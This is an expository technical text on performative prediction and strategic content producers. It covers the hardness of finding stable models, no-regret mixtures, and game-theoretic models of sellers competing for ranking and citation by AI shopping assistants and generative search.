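PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, though it may be hard to find. The standard example is a network of one-way streets in which each junction has at most one street in and one street out. You start at a junction with a street out but none in, and look for a dead end. You can't return to a junction you have visited, because the first has no street in and each of the others has only the one you arrived by. The network is finite, so if you keep driving you must reach a dead end. But a short computer program can describe a network with more junctions than anyone could visit, and nobody knows a method that always finds a dead end quickly.

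A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to this class and a fast method for solving it would yield fast methods for every other problem in the class. A method is fast if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. Finding a Nash equilibrium is also PPAD-complete. In a Nash equilibrium, each player picks moves at random, and no player could do better by changing only their own odds. A fast general method for finding stable models would therefore yield a fast method for finding Nash equilibria.

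### Turning a fixed-point problem into a shop

The proof disguises other hard problems as retraining problems. Take a continuous function T that maps a box of parameter vectors into itself. Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point, where T(θ) = θ, but finding one approximately is PPAD-hard in general. Now imagine a shop with loss ½‖z − θ‖² in which deploying θ always produces the single data point

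z = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ),

where λ is a small positive number. The best fit to a single point is the point itself, so retraining moves the model from θ to z. The model stays put exactly when T(θ) = θ. Anyone who could find this shop's stable model would have found a fixed point of T.

The feedback in this shop need not be strong. Here β = γ = 1, so if T stretches distances by at most a factor of q, then ρ is at most 1 + λq, which is close to 1 when λ is small. But a small λ also shrinks every retraining step. A model that barely changes may still be far from a fixed point of T, so the search needs a finer tolerance, and only accurate answers are hard to find when ρ is just above 1.

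Let the tolerance ε be the largest reduction in loss that any permitted change of model could achieve, as estimated from the gradient of the loss at the current model. For squared error and affine shifts, with every parameter between 0 and 1, Anagnostides and colleagues show that the problem is hard even when ρ is at most 1 + ε/0.0147, which is about 1.2 for ε = 0.003. Fast methods exist if ρ exceeds 1 by much less than ε.

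The affine case is hard because the parameters have limits. Without limits, finding a stable model would only require solving a system of linear equations. With limits, some parameters get stuck at 0 or 1, as θ got stuck at 10 in the runaway example, and the solver has to find which ones. Each of the d parameters can be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between, so there are 3ᵈ combinations.

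Running more experiments would not help there, because d + 1 well-chosen deployments reveal an affine reaction completely if noise is negligible. The remaining difficulty is computational. Anagnostides and colleagues show that when the reaction isn't affine, any method that learns about the loop only by retraining needs, in the worst case, a number of retrainings that grows exponentially with d. This result holds regardless of the operator's computing power and doesn't depend on any unproven assumption.

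### What worst-case hardness means for a platform

The PPAD result depends on the assumption that PPAD problems have no fast general method. Such assumptions can fail. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. Many other hardness results had relied on that hypothesis, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. The new algorithm still takes more than polynomial time, so it doesn't make PPAD problems easy. A proof that P = NP would, but that question remains open.

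If the assumption holds, it limits actual shops as well as computers. Suppose a computer can quickly simulate both the sellers' reactions and the operator's training. If every such shop reached a stable model within a modest number of rounds, simulating the shop would quickly solve a PPAD-complete problem. So some shops with ρ above 1 must take extremely long to settle, or never settle, whatever practical training schedule the operator picks.

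The hardness result doesn't show that any particular shop is a hard case. In the hard cases, the reactions encode a puzzle, and there is no obvious reason why real sellers' reactions would. Plain retraining converged in the credit-scoring experiment with ρ near 10,000. Anagnostides and colleagues prove hardness only for a variant of strategic classification in which Jury also influences Contestant's costs, for example through audits. They leave open whether stable models are hard to find in the standard version, and suspect that the problem may be easier there.

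Worst-case hardness is often a poor guide to practice. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that we are running out of real-world problems for which we would still need P = NP. An operator with ρ above 1 may well find a stable model, but this isn't guaranteed.

### Asking for a mixture instead

Farina and Perdomo get around the obstacle by letting the operator choose at random among several models. Write μ for such a mixture and E_μ for the average over models θ drawn from it. The mixture is stable to within ε if every single rival model θ′ satisfies

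E_μ[Risk(θ, D(θ))] ≤ E_μ[Risk(θ′, D(θ))] + ε.

On the left, each model is evaluated only on the data it brings about, while on the right, one fixed alternative model is evaluated on all the data the mixture brings about. If the mixture contains just one model, this is the earlier definition of a stable model with a tolerance added.

When the loss is convex, such mixtures exist for every positive ε, even if the data change discontinuously. For every rival, there is a mixture it cannot beat, which is the one that always deploys that rival. The minimax theorem then implies that there is a single mixture that no rival beats by more than ε.

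One can find it with a no-regret algorithm. In each round t, the algorithm deploys a model θ_t and then sees a data point z_t. Its regret after T rounds is

Regret_T = Σ ℓ(z_t; θ_t) − min over θ of Σ ℓ(z_t; θ),

the extra loss compared with the best fixed model in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm keeps Regret_T/T heading to zero even if an opponent picks every data point after seeing the model. Sellers who rewrite their pages for the latest assistant are no worse than such an opponent.

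Farina and Perdomo proved that if the operator picks uniformly at random among θ_1, …, θ_T, the mixture is stable to within Regret_T/T. This result holds for any distribution map, even when ρ is very large or infinite.

The proof has to bridge one gap. Regret counts losses on the data points that happened to turn up, whereas stability concerns expected losses on D(θ_t). Fix a rival θ′ and let V_t be the difference between the two:

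V_t = E[ℓ(z; θ_t) − ℓ(z; θ′)] − [ℓ(z_t; θ_t) − ℓ(z_t; θ′)], with z drawn from D(θ_t).

The earlier data determine θ_t before z_t arrives, and z_t is a fresh draw from D(θ_t). Given everything that happened before round t, V_t therefore has mean zero, which makes the V_t a martingale difference sequence. Their expected sum is zero even though each V_t may depend on past results, so only the regret remains.

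The argument never compares D(θ_t) with the data from any other model, so it still holds when D jumps. The guarantee is an average over the random data, and a single run has an additional error term that shrinks roughly like 1/√T.

How fast the tolerance falls depends on the loss. If the loss is strongly convex, the operator can retrain each time on all the data so far, and the tolerance falls like (log T)/T. Gradient descent with shrinking steps achieves the same rate, or 1/√T if the loss is only convex. Squared error and log loss without a penalty term are not strongly convex at every data point, but the online Newton step method achieves d(log T)/T for them.

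The guarantee requires convex losses. In a later paper, Farina and Perdomo give an example in which the model is a number θ between 0 and 1, the data z always equal the deployed model, and the loss is 1 − (z − θ)². Every model then has the worst possible loss on its own data, and for any mixture of models, some single model has a loss at least ¼ lower on the data the mixture produces. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover neural rankers whose weights all change in training. It does cover a ranker that retrains only its last layer and keeps the rest of the network frozen, provided its losses and gradients are bounded, and the operator no longer has to show that ρ is below 1.

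### The loop that alternates between 0 and 1

In the cut-off example, where the outcome is 1 if θ is below ½ and 0 otherwise, retraining on the latest data makes θ alternate between 0 and 1. The squared error is 1 in every round, while a fixed θ = ½ would have had an error of ¼ on the same data. The average regret stays at ¾, so this retraining is not a no-regret algorithm, and the mixture of 0 and 1 is not stable.

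If the operator instead fits each model to all the outcomes so far, the model is simply their average:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model θ | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 3/7 |
| Outcome | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The models approach ½, which is also the performative optimum here. The mixture's average loss exceeds that of the best single alternative by 0.19 after ten rounds and by 0.025 after 100. The general bound on this excess after T rounds, (1 + ln T)/T, gives 0.33 and 0.056.

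The outcomes, though, keep switching between 0 and 1 because every second model falls just short of the cut-off. If the outcome stood for the format of every page in a shop, the sellers would still be rewriting the whole catalogue in almost every round.

### When deployments are scarce

The no-regret method deploys a new model every round, which is a problem for a platform limited to a few dozen deployments a year. If the limit is 36 and the target is ε = 0.01, then by the bound from the last example, retraining on all past data needs about 765 deployments, which would take about 21 years.

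The method in Farina and Perdomo's later paper needs about d log(1/ε) deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors, and again works for any distribution map as long as the loss is convex. After each deployment, the operator measures the average gradient of the loss at the deployed model. By convexity, no model on the uphill side of the deployed one can have a lower average loss on the data that the deployed model produces. The operator excludes that side from the search and next deploys a model near the middle of the remaining region.

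Each step removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining volume. The region has to shrink to a width of roughly ε in each of d directions, so its volume has to fall to about εᵈ of its starting value, which takes about d log(1/ε) steps. The operator then calculates how often to use each deployed model so that no other model beats the mixture by more than ε. This calculation uses the recorded gradients and needs no further deployments.

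For a ranker with ten adjustable parameters, the formula gives about 46 deployments, or 15 months. Each deployment needs on the order of 1/ε² = 10,000 data points, which a large platform can collect within hours. But with 1,000 parameters, it gives about 4,600 deployments, or 128 years. The bound for the older method, retraining on all past data, doesn't explicitly include the number of parameters, so on these rough figures that method is better above about 170 parameters. The new method suits operators who want high accuracy and adjust only a few weights.

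No method can do much better when ε is below roughly 1/d. Farina and Perdomo prove this by constructing loops in which a deployment reveals only the value and slope of a hidden convex function at one point. Averaging the models in a stable mixture gives a point that nearly minimizes that function, and earlier work had shown that finding such a point takes on the order of d log(1/ε) queries in the worst case.

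### From a mixture back to one model

When ρ is at most 1, the operator doesn't have to keep randomizing. Let θ̄ be the average of the mixture's parameters and θ* the best fit to the data from θ̄. Farina and Perdomo show that the loss of θ̄ on its own data exceeds that of θ* by at most

ε + ½(Lβ − γ)(E_μ‖θ − θ*‖² + E_μ‖θ − θ̄‖²).

If ρ ≤ 1, then Lβ ≤ γ and the second term can't be positive, so θ̄ is itself stable to within ε. If ρ > 1, the second term grows with the spread of the mixture, which weakens the guarantee.

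The threshold case s = −1 in the one-number example shows why averaging helps. Retraining from 0 alternates between 1 and 0 forever, but the average of those two models is ½, the stable model.

The theorem requires a slightly stricter kind of mixture, for which no rival looks better even when the operator judges rivals by the gradients at the deployed models rather than by their actual loss. The few-deployments method produces such mixtures if each deployment collects enough data.

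### What a stable mixture is worth

Farina and Perdomo argue that their theorem explains why common learning procedures do not produce runaway feedback loops. That seems too strong. In the runaway example, where s = 1.2 and θ is limited to between 0 and 10, full retraining from θ = 0 reaches 10 in seven rounds. Retraining on all past data, which is a no-regret algorithm, also reaches 10, but takes about 160 rounds. It then stays there, so the theorem is correct, but the loop ran away until it reached the limit.

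The only stable model in this example, at the limit θ = 10, also has the highest risk of all the permitted models. Ignoring noise, the performative risk is ½(1 + 0.2θ)², which is 0.5 at θ = 0 and 4.5 at θ = 10. Earlier papers had proved that this can happen, and Farina and Perdomo call finding conditions under which stable models are also optimal an important open problem.

A mixture can also pass the test by making the data hard for any single model to fit. Suppose the operator deploys θ = 0 in 99% of rounds and θ = 10 in the rest. The data are 1 when θ = 0 and 13 when θ = 10. Each deployed model is scored only on the data it produces, and the average loss is 0.54. A rival model is scored on all the data, and the best one, θ′ = 1.12, has a loss of 0.71. The mixture therefore counts as stable, even though retraining on the data from θ = 0 would immediately change that model. The stricter,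 gradient-based test rejects this mixture and accepts only the one that always deploys θ = 10.

Using a mixture in a shop also raises a practical problem, because the theory assumes that people react to the particular model drawn. In Farina and Perdomo's example, a school system draws a model at random and students respond to its prediction about them. A shop could likewise give each shopper a randomly drawn assistant. But a seller writes one page for all shoppers and would adapt it to the whole mixture, so the log would no longer match the data in the theorem. To make it match, the operator would have to keep each model in place until sellers had adapted to it, and then switch. The assistant would then never stop changing, and sellers would keep having reasons to rewrite their pages.

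Farina and Perdomo also extend their theorem to loops with memory, where the data depend on the entire history of deployed models. The theorem then guarantees that no fixed model would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the data that actually appeared. This guarantee doesn't give the operator a mixture to keep using, because sellers who have been through the whole sequence may react differently the next time.

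The theorem guarantees nothing about the quality of the content because it holds for every distribution map, including one in which sellers respond to every possible assistant with false claims that shoppers believe. A no-regret operator in that shop gets the same bound as one whose sellers are honest.

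## Proofs about producers competing under a fixed ranking rule

The proofs about retraining assume a given reaction from sellers. Game theorists instead hold the assistant fixed and use each seller's payoff to work out whether the sellers ever stop changing their behavior.

### Two sellers and one prize

Suppose two sellers compete for a prize worth 1, and each chooses how much to spend on effort. If the seller who spends more always wins and ties are broken at random, there is no pure Nash equilibrium. When one seller spends more than the other, the winner could spend slightly less and still win. When both spend the same amount below 1, either could spend slightly more and turn an even chance into a certain win. When both spend the same amount and it is 1 or more, each loses money on average and would do better spending nothing.

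Suppose the sellers take turns choosing efforts in multiples of 0.1. Each overtakes the other by 0.1 until one reaches 0.9. Overtaking again would take effort worth as much as the prize, so the loser drops to 0. The winner then has no reason to stay at 0.9, so it drops to 0.1, and the cycle repeats.

This contest has an equilibrium only if sellers randomize. In the symmetric equilibrium in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022), each seller draws an effort uniformly between 0 and 1. An effort of x then wins with probability x and costs x, so on average every choice earns zero and the sellers together spend the full value of the prize.

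Now suppose the assistant shares out exposure in proportion to effort, which economists call a Tullock contest. A seller with effort x facing effort y earns

x/(x + y) − x.

The best reply to an effort of y is √y − y, and two efforts are best replies to each other only when both are ¼. The sellers reach ¼ quickly: if one starts at 0.04, the successive replies are 0.16, 0.24 and 0.2499. Each seller ends up with half the exposure and a profit of ¼.

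Whether shoppers benefit from this stability depends on what the effort does. If it makes pages more useful, the winning page that shoppers see reflects an average effort of 0.67 when sellers randomize and 0.54 when they cycle, but only 0.25 when they settle. If the effort is gaming, settled sellers waste half as much as randomizing ones. A generator that makes effort ten times cheaper changes neither comparison, because sellers do ten times as much and spend the same as before.

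### Producers with a page they prefer

A seller chooses more than an amount of effort, and usually has a page it would rather publish. Madmon, Pipano and colleagues (2023), in *The Search for Stability*, represent each page as a point x_i in a space of features. The shopper's request is a point x* in the same space, and x_i⁰ is the producer's original page. The producer's payoff is

u_i = r_i − c·d(x_i, x_i⁰),

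where r_i is its share of exposure, c sets the cost of departing from the original, and d is the squared distance between two pages, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Many search engines follow the probability ranking principle, which puts the document most likely to be relevant first. In this model, the page closest to the request gets all the exposure. This rule is best for users when the pages are fixed, but producers can change their pages. For example, suppose two producers both have original pages at 0, the request is at 1, and c is above ½. If both stay at 0, either can take all the exposure by moving slightly towards the request. If both are at 1, each one's cost exceeds the value of its half of the exposure. If one is at 1 and the other at 0, the one at 1 can move back to ½ and still win at a quarter of the cost. Madmon and colleagues show that in every other combination, too, some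 producer can gain by moving.

When c is below ½, this example does have an equilibrium, in which both producers publish exactly the page the shopper asked for and neither can get any closer. Generators that make rewriting easier might therefore stabilize some winner-takes-all contests, provided that producers can match the request exactly.

In Madmon and colleagues' simulations with two producers, most winner-takes-all runs never settled. The producers took turns editing their pages to match the request slightly better than the other's, until one gave up and returned almost to its original page. The other then moved back towards its own original as far as it could while still ranking first, and the loser began competing again. Users got nearly perfect pages just before one producer gave up and much worse ones once both had retreated.

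By contrast, the same rule is stable in an older model. In *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games*, Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz (2018) proved that any better-response dynamics reaches a pure Nash equilibrium under the probability ranking principle, but can fail to reach one under other ranking methods. Their producers choose from a finite list of topics, so they can't overtake each other by ever smaller margins. A finite list doesn't rule out cycles by itself, so convergence still had to be proved. The stability of winner-takes-all ranking thus depends on whether producers mostly choose what to write about or mostly make small changes to how they write it, which AI generators make easier.

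### Potential games

The usual way to prove that producers settle is to find a potential, a single function Φ of all the pages that tracks everyone's incentives. Whenever one producer changes its page, Φ must change by exactly as much as that producer's payoff:

Φ(new pages) − Φ(old pages) = u_i(new pages) − u_i(old pages).

Every profitable move then raises Φ, so the producers can never return to an earlier set of pages. If Φ varies by at most 2 and producers only make moves that gain them at least 0.01, they must stop within 200 moves, whatever order they move in. A game with such a function is called a potential game.

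Madmon and colleagues designed a rule that has one. Under their linear rule, a producer's share depends on how much closer its page is to the request than the other pages are on average:

r_i = 1/n + m·[average of d(x_j, x*) over the other producers − d(x_i, x*)].

Here n is the number of producers and m is a slope of at most 1/n, which keeps every share from going negative. The other producers' pages only add a constant to producer i's payoff, so its best page is the same whatever they do. With m = 1/n, that page is

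x_i = (x* + cn·x_i⁰)/(1 + cn).

For two producers and c = ½, it lies halfway between the original page and the request.

The drawback is a weak incentive. Even a perfect page among useless ones gets at most 2/n of the exposure. With 50 producers, that limit is 4%, compared with 2% for an average page.

The softmax rule is a compromise between this and winner-takes-all:

r_i = exp(−κ·d(x_i, x*)) / Σ exp(−κ·d(x_j, x*)).

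The sharpness κ sets how strongly the rule favours the closest page. At κ = 0 all producers get equal shares, and as κ grows the rule approaches winner-takes-all. Madmon and colleagues proved that softmax has no potential unless κ = 0. They also found a cycle of four profitable moves at κ = 5, so producers are not guaranteed to settle. But at the positions they list, each move gains its producer less than 0.00003 of the prize, too little for a real seller to notice. Their simulations of softmax converged at every sharpness they tried.

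### Sharing exposure in proportion

The softmax rule belongs to a larger family in which each producer's share is proportional to some decreasing function g of its distance from the request:

r_i = g(d(x_i, x*)) / Σ g(d(x_j, x*)).

*On the Convergence of No-Regret Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (Madmon, Pipano and colleagues, 2024) proves that if every producer uses a no-regret algorithm, the kind of learning rule the operator used in the previous section, the producers' average pages approach a Nash equilibrium whenever g is concave. A concave function's graph never bends upward, as with g(d) = b − d, where b > 1, and g(d) = √(1 − d). Softmax uses g(d) = exp(−κd), which is convex, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

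Concavity of g makes each producer's payoff concave in its own page, so there are no separate peaks to jump between, and convex in the other producers' pages. The shares also sum to 1. Even-Dar, Mansour and Nadav had already proved that no-regret learning converges on average in games with these properties. The pages could keep moving while their averages settle, much as the outcomes kept flipping in the cut-off example when the operator retrained on all past data. In the simulations, the pages settled too.

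The choice of g also affects who benefits. Rules that spread exposure more evenly left producers better off, because producers stayed closer to their original pages. However, these rules gave users less relevant pages and took longer to converge. Adding producers also made pages less relevant, since each producer had a smaller chance of winning and put less effort into competing.

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers* (Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz, 2018) had earlier proposed a different way of sharing, the Shapley mediator, which guarantees a pure equilibrium and satisfies several fairness conditions. If two lamps would satisfy a shopper with probabilities 0.6 and 0.9, the sellers split the first 0.6 equally and the better lamp's seller gets the remaining 0.3. The assistant therefore shows the better lamp 60% of the time, the other lamp 30% of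 the time, and nothing the remaining 10% of the time, which a shop might not want even for the sake of stability.

### Several audiences

When there are many kinds of users, producers must also decide whom to write for. Jagadeesan and colleagues represent a page as a vector p whose direction is its genre and whose length is its quality. Each user also has a vector and sees the page whose vector has the largest dot product with their own. Producing a page costs ‖p‖^q, where q ≥ 1. No pure equilibrium exists for any set of users, because a producer tied with another gains by raising its page's quality slightly. A symmetric equilibrium in which producers randomize their choices always exists.

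Whether these producers specialize depends on how fast costs rise with quality. Suppose half the users care only about brightness and half only about looks, and a page's cost is its Euclidean length raised to the power q. A page of quality 1 for one group costs 1. A page of quality 1 for both groups has length √2 and costs 2^(q/2), which exceeds the cost of two specialized pages when q is above 2. Jagadeesan and colleagues found that 2 is the exact threshold for this case. For two equal groups whose vectors are at an angle, the threshold is 2/(1 − cosine of the angle), so at 60 degrees it is 4.

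Competition drives profits to zero when all producers make the same genre, as in the effort contest, but producers can earn a profit when they specialize. Neither the number of producers nor a generator that cut all costs by the same factor would change the threshold, because only the exponent q matters.

Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022) developed a related model, the exposure game, in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*. It has no production costs, but producers must choose vectors of limited length. The ranker uses softmax, which allows for exploration and unpredictable users. Whether equilibria exist, and what they look like, can depend on technical details such as whether the ranker's vectors may contain negative numbers.

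Hron and colleagues suggest computing these equilibria before deployment to audit what content a ranker would encourage. They tried this on the film data set MovieLens and the music data set LastFM, and found that the diversity of the resulting content depended strongly on how much the algorithm explored. The accuracy of such an audit depends on how well it models the producers.

### Competing to be cited

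A search engine that writes an answer and cites its sources sets producers a different target. Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, assume that the closer a page is to the answer, the more likely the system is to cite it. But the answer is partly made from the pages, so a producer that rewrites its page also moves the target. They model the answer as

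y = w·(average of the k pages closest to the question) + (1 − w)·z,

where z stands for what the language model already knows and w is the weight of the retrieved pages. Producers have the same payoffs as before, with r_i now the share of citations. If w = 0 and z is the question itself, the target stops moving and the model reduces to the earlier one.

Suppose three producers compete under a winner-takes-all rule with c = 1. Their original pages are all at 0.5, and the answer is the average of their current pages. They currently publish at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so the answer is 0.7. The first producer moves to 0.8, the midpoint of the other two pages. That makes the answer 0.8 as well, and the first producer gets the citation. The second producer then moves to 0.85, again the midpoint of the other two pages, the third moves to 0.825, and so on. Dekel and colleagues proved that every such move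 gains its producer more than 0.75, so the sequence never ends.

The citation keeps passing from one producer to the next, but someone who reads only the answers might think the system had settled, because they approach 0.833 and each change is half the size of the last. The question doesn't affect any of this, because the answer consists entirely of the three pages. Those pages have moved a third of the way across the space from where all three producers wanted to be.

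In other cases no equilibrium exists. In one example, the answer is the average of the two pages closest to the question, the question is at 1, and c is above one third. One producer's original page is at 1, and it stays there. The other two start from 0 and compete for the second place in the answer. Whichever is closer to the question gets in and shares the citations equally with the first producer, so the other has a reason to move closer still. When moving closer is no longer worth the citations, one of them returns to 0 and the competition restarts.

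Dekel and colleagues proved that softmax has no potential function here either, and that for some sets of producers, endless cycles exist once κ is large enough. These cycles can be much bigger than the one with a fixed request. Let the answer again be the average of three pages, with κ = 5 and c = 0.55. Ann's original page is at 1, and her current page is at 0.4. Bob's and Cem's original and current pages are all at 0.

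Ann returns to 1, because she saves slightly more in costs than she loses in citations. Her move pulls the answer from 0.13 up to 0.33, and Cem moves to 0.4 to be near it. Ann moves back to 0.4 to get some of the citations. Cem then returns home to 0. His move pulls the answer down, so he keeps the same share of citations at no cost. All three are back where they started. The gains range from about 0.7% to 9% of the prize, and a seller could plausibly notice the larger ones.

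**Linear.** The linear rule, with distances now measured from the answer, still has a potential if all n pages enter the answer:

Φ = −(1 − w)m Σ d(x_i, z) − [wm(n − 2)/(n(n − 1))] Σ d(x_i, x_j) − c Σ d(x_i, x_i⁰).

The middle sum runs over all pairs of pages. The three terms pull each page towards the language model's prior knowledge, the other pages and its own original, respectively. When w = 1, the first term disappears, so nothing pulls the pages towards the question. The pulls between pages cancel out when added up, so at equilibrium the average page equals the average of the originals. The producers have made their pages more alike without changing the answer.

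The guarantee fails when only some pages enter the answer. A potential exists only if the effect of producer j's page on i's incentive to move equals the effect of i's page on j's incentive. If i's page is in the answer and j's is not, i can shift the target but j can't, and under the linear rule the two effects have opposite signs. Dekel and colleagues give a cycle of eight moves with three producers, two of whose pages enter the answer. Each move raises the payoff of the producer who makes it by at least 0.0066.

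Search systems on the open web retrieve a few pages out of millions, so the linear guarantee doesn't apply to them. It could apply in a niche with few suppliers, or on a platform that draws on a fixed set of sources.

### Stability and what users get

Dekel and colleagues simulated five producers with two-dimensional pages, c = ½ and κ = 1. They ran each setting 500 times, for up to 1,000 steps. When all pages entered the answer, softmax and linear attribution converged in every run, with softmax faster, while winner-takes-all almost never converged. Convergence became rarer under both softmax and linear attribution when fewer pages entered the answer, but giving the pages more weight in the answer didn't make it rarer.

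They scored users' benefit by how close the answer was to the question and how close the cited pages were to the answer. With all pages in the answer, winner-takes-all did better on both measures, even though it was unstable, except at w = 1, where the answer came only from the producers' pages and was less relevant than under the other rules. This may be because producers can pull the answer away from the question while chasing each other, as in the example with three producers. Producers did much worse under winner-takes-all because they had to move further from their original pages.

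The best rule therefore depends on how much weight producers' payoffs are given. In their comparison, winner-takes-all was generally best when that weight was low, linear attribution when it was intermediate, and softmax when it was high.

This appears to contradict *The Search for Stability*, where instability hurt users in the long run. In that paper, softmax with κ at 5 or 10 gave users more relevant pages than winner-takes-all did, because it kept pages close to the request without the collapses. But Dekel and colleagues tested κ only up to 2, and at κ = 1 the earlier paper also found winner-takes-all better for users. So users may benefit from a strong reward for relevance, with instability as a side effect, and a sharper softmax might give them the same benefit in cited answers. Nobody has shown this, and the cycle with Ann, Bob and Cem at κ = 5 is a reason for caution.

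Both comparisons penalize producers only for the distance from their original page, so a producer that rewrites a thousand times incurs no greater penalty than one that makes the same change once. That is a fair approximation for a generator, but it understates the burden of instability on someone who writes by hand.

### Human writers and generators

In the models so far, a producer's tools matter only through its costs. *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead includes a generator that learns from human content, and models competition for users' attention as a Tullock contest. The generator's competitiveness grows as a·s^b, where s is the total amount of human content and b is between 0 and 1.

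If the generator is a separate competitor that no human producer can use, there is exactly one pure equilibrium, as long as the generator's ability grows at least as fast with s as the audience does. Common learning rules lead the producers to it. In large markets with a single topic, the generator reduces total human output by at most a constant factor, which Yao and colleagues take as a sign of symbiosis. That interpretation seems generous, because with the default settings of their simulations, the bound still allows human output to fall by more than 60%, and in those simulations both output and earnings fell as the generator improved.

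If every producer can use the generator for free, however, there may be no pure equilibrium when there is more than one topic. In the paper's example, one producer switches to the generator and the other responds by writing less. The generator then has less to learn from and gets worse, so the first producer goes back to writing. The second producer now has a reason to switch, and the cycle repeats with the roles reversed. This cycle relies on the generator getting worse as soon as people write less. A trained model keeps what it learned, so in practice the cycle would be slow, or would need a generator that depends on fresh pages.

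With a single topic, an equilibrium exists under a mild condition, and the producers with the highest costs use the generator. Their share grows as the generator improves or as the number of producers outgrows the audience. In simulations, the few who kept writing their own content could earn more on average than before, because less efficient writers had stopped competing with them.

### Text, uncertainty and retraining

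All the models with pages treat a page as a point that its producer can move freely. A generator can only produce text, so it may not be able to reach the ideal point or even the next point on the way there. The averages in the no-regret theorem have the same problem, because the average of ten pages in a feature space may not correspond to any text that someone could write. An actual answer isn't an average of its sources either, since a language model can ignore a page, contradict it, or cite it for a single sentence. Experiments with real text, which a later section covers, are needed to find out how much these simplifications matter.

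Producers in most of these models also know the ranking rule and what they would earn from any change. A real seller has to estimate this from sales. In Madmon and colleagues' softmax cycle, a seller would need to measure its share of exposure to within about 0.00002 to tell whether a move was profitable, which would take hundreds of millions of visits. Noise in these estimates could end some cycles, but it could also make sellers abandon a good page after an unlucky week. Dekel and colleagues leave open whether less-informed producers would make the system more stable. This problem affects the linear rule with a fixed request least, because a producer needs to know only the request and its own original page, not what its competitors are doing.

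None of the page models distinguishes true pages from false ones. A false claim that brings a page closer to the request counts as relevance, and only the penalty for changing the original page discourages it. Proofs about when ranking rewards deception need a separate measure of the content's value to readers.

Finally, retraining the assistant changes the ranking rule under which the producers have settled. Under the linear rule, if retraining moves the assistant's ideal page by some distance, each producer's best page moves by 1/(1 + cn) of that distance. For two producers, that is half the distance at c = ½ and ten elevenths at c = 0.05. Lowering the rewriting cost c therefore raises the sensitivity L here too, even though the producers always settle between one retraining and the next.

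## Proofs about rankers and producers that learn together

In practice, sellers rewrite their pages while the operator retrains the assistant, so each side adapts while the other is changing. A small linear example shows how much the outcome depends on how quickly each side adapts.

Let w be the weight that the assistant puts on long specifications, and let m be the amount of padding that sellers add to lengthen theirs. Padding makes length a worse guide to what shoppers buy, so the weight that best fits the log is 1 − 1.5m. A higher weight makes padding more profitable, so the sellers' best amount is 1.5w. In each round, the operator moves a fraction η of the way to its best weight, and the sellers move a fraction κ of the way to their best amount:

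w(t+1) = w(t) + η[1 − 1.5m(t) − w(t)]

m(t+1) = m(t) + κ[1.5w(t) − m(t)]

Here κ is a speed, not the sharpness of the softmax rule. The resting point is w = 0.31 and m = 0.46 whatever the speeds, but the two sides don't always reach it. Each round multiplies their deviations from it by a matrix with rows (1 − η, −1.5η) and (1.5κ, 1 − κ). In the long run, the deviations grow or shrink per round by a factor equal to the largest modulus among the matrix's eigenvalues.

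| Operator's speed η | Sellers' speed κ | Factor per round | Deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.50 | double in about 2 rounds |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 | halve in about 7 rounds |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.06 | double in about 12 rounds |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.67 | halve in about 2 rounds |

At full speed, starting from zero, the weight goes to 1, 1, −1.25, −1.25 and then 3.81. The assistant rewards length, so sellers add padding. Length then stops predicting sales, and the assistant starts to penalize it. In response, sellers cut even useful details, which makes length informative again.

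If a is the strength of both reactions, here 1.5, the loop settles exactly when

1/η + 1/κ > 1 + a².

When sellers move at full speed, the operator has to keep η below 0.44. If cheaper rewriting raises a to 2, the limit falls to 0.25. Generators can therefore destabilize the loop by making sellers react either faster or more strongly.

Delay causes part of the instability. In the third row of the table, sellers respond to the previous round's weight, so the operator retrains on pages written for an assistant it has already replaced. If the operator waited one more round before each retraining so that sellers could catch up, the same half-step would multiply the deviation by −0.625, and the loop would settle.

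Changing the speeds can't stabilize the loop if the two reactions reinforce each other. For example, if shoppers buy whatever has the longest specification, so that the best-fitting weight is 1 + 1.5m, the loop diverges at every combination of speeds.

### Several learners

*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) studies several models trained on data that all of them influence. One of its examples is navigation apps whose recommended routes jointly determine how long each trip takes. Competing shopping assistants that read the same product pages would be another. A set of models is a stable equilibrium if each is the best fit to the data that they bring about together.

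Let ρᵢ be learner i's feedback ratio, with its sensitivity measured against changes in all the models at once. Narang and colleagues proved that if each learner's loss depends only on its own model and data, and

√(ρ₁² + … + ρₙ²) < 1,

there is exactly one stable equilibrium, and repeated retraining by everyone converges to it at a linear rate. The proof is the contraction argument for a single ranker, applied to all the parameters together. The condition gets harder to meet as learners are added: with equal ratios, each must be below 0.71 for two learners and below 0.1 for a hundred.

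The linear example fits this format if the sellers count as a second learner with loss ½(m − 1.5w)². Both ratios are 1.5, so the combined ratio is 2.12 and the theorem gives no guarantee. A guarantee would require reactions weaker than 0.71, but full retraining settles whenever they are weaker than 1, and small enough steps settle at any strength. As with a single ranker, the theorem uses only the sizes of the reactions, not their signs, which are opposite here.

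Narang and colleagues included strategic users' reactions in the distribution map instead of treating the users as learners, and left the study of both layers to later work. Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026), in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, kept the same condition and derived confidence intervals for models that operators retrain on finite logs. The uncertainty in each round includes errors carried over from all earlier rounds.

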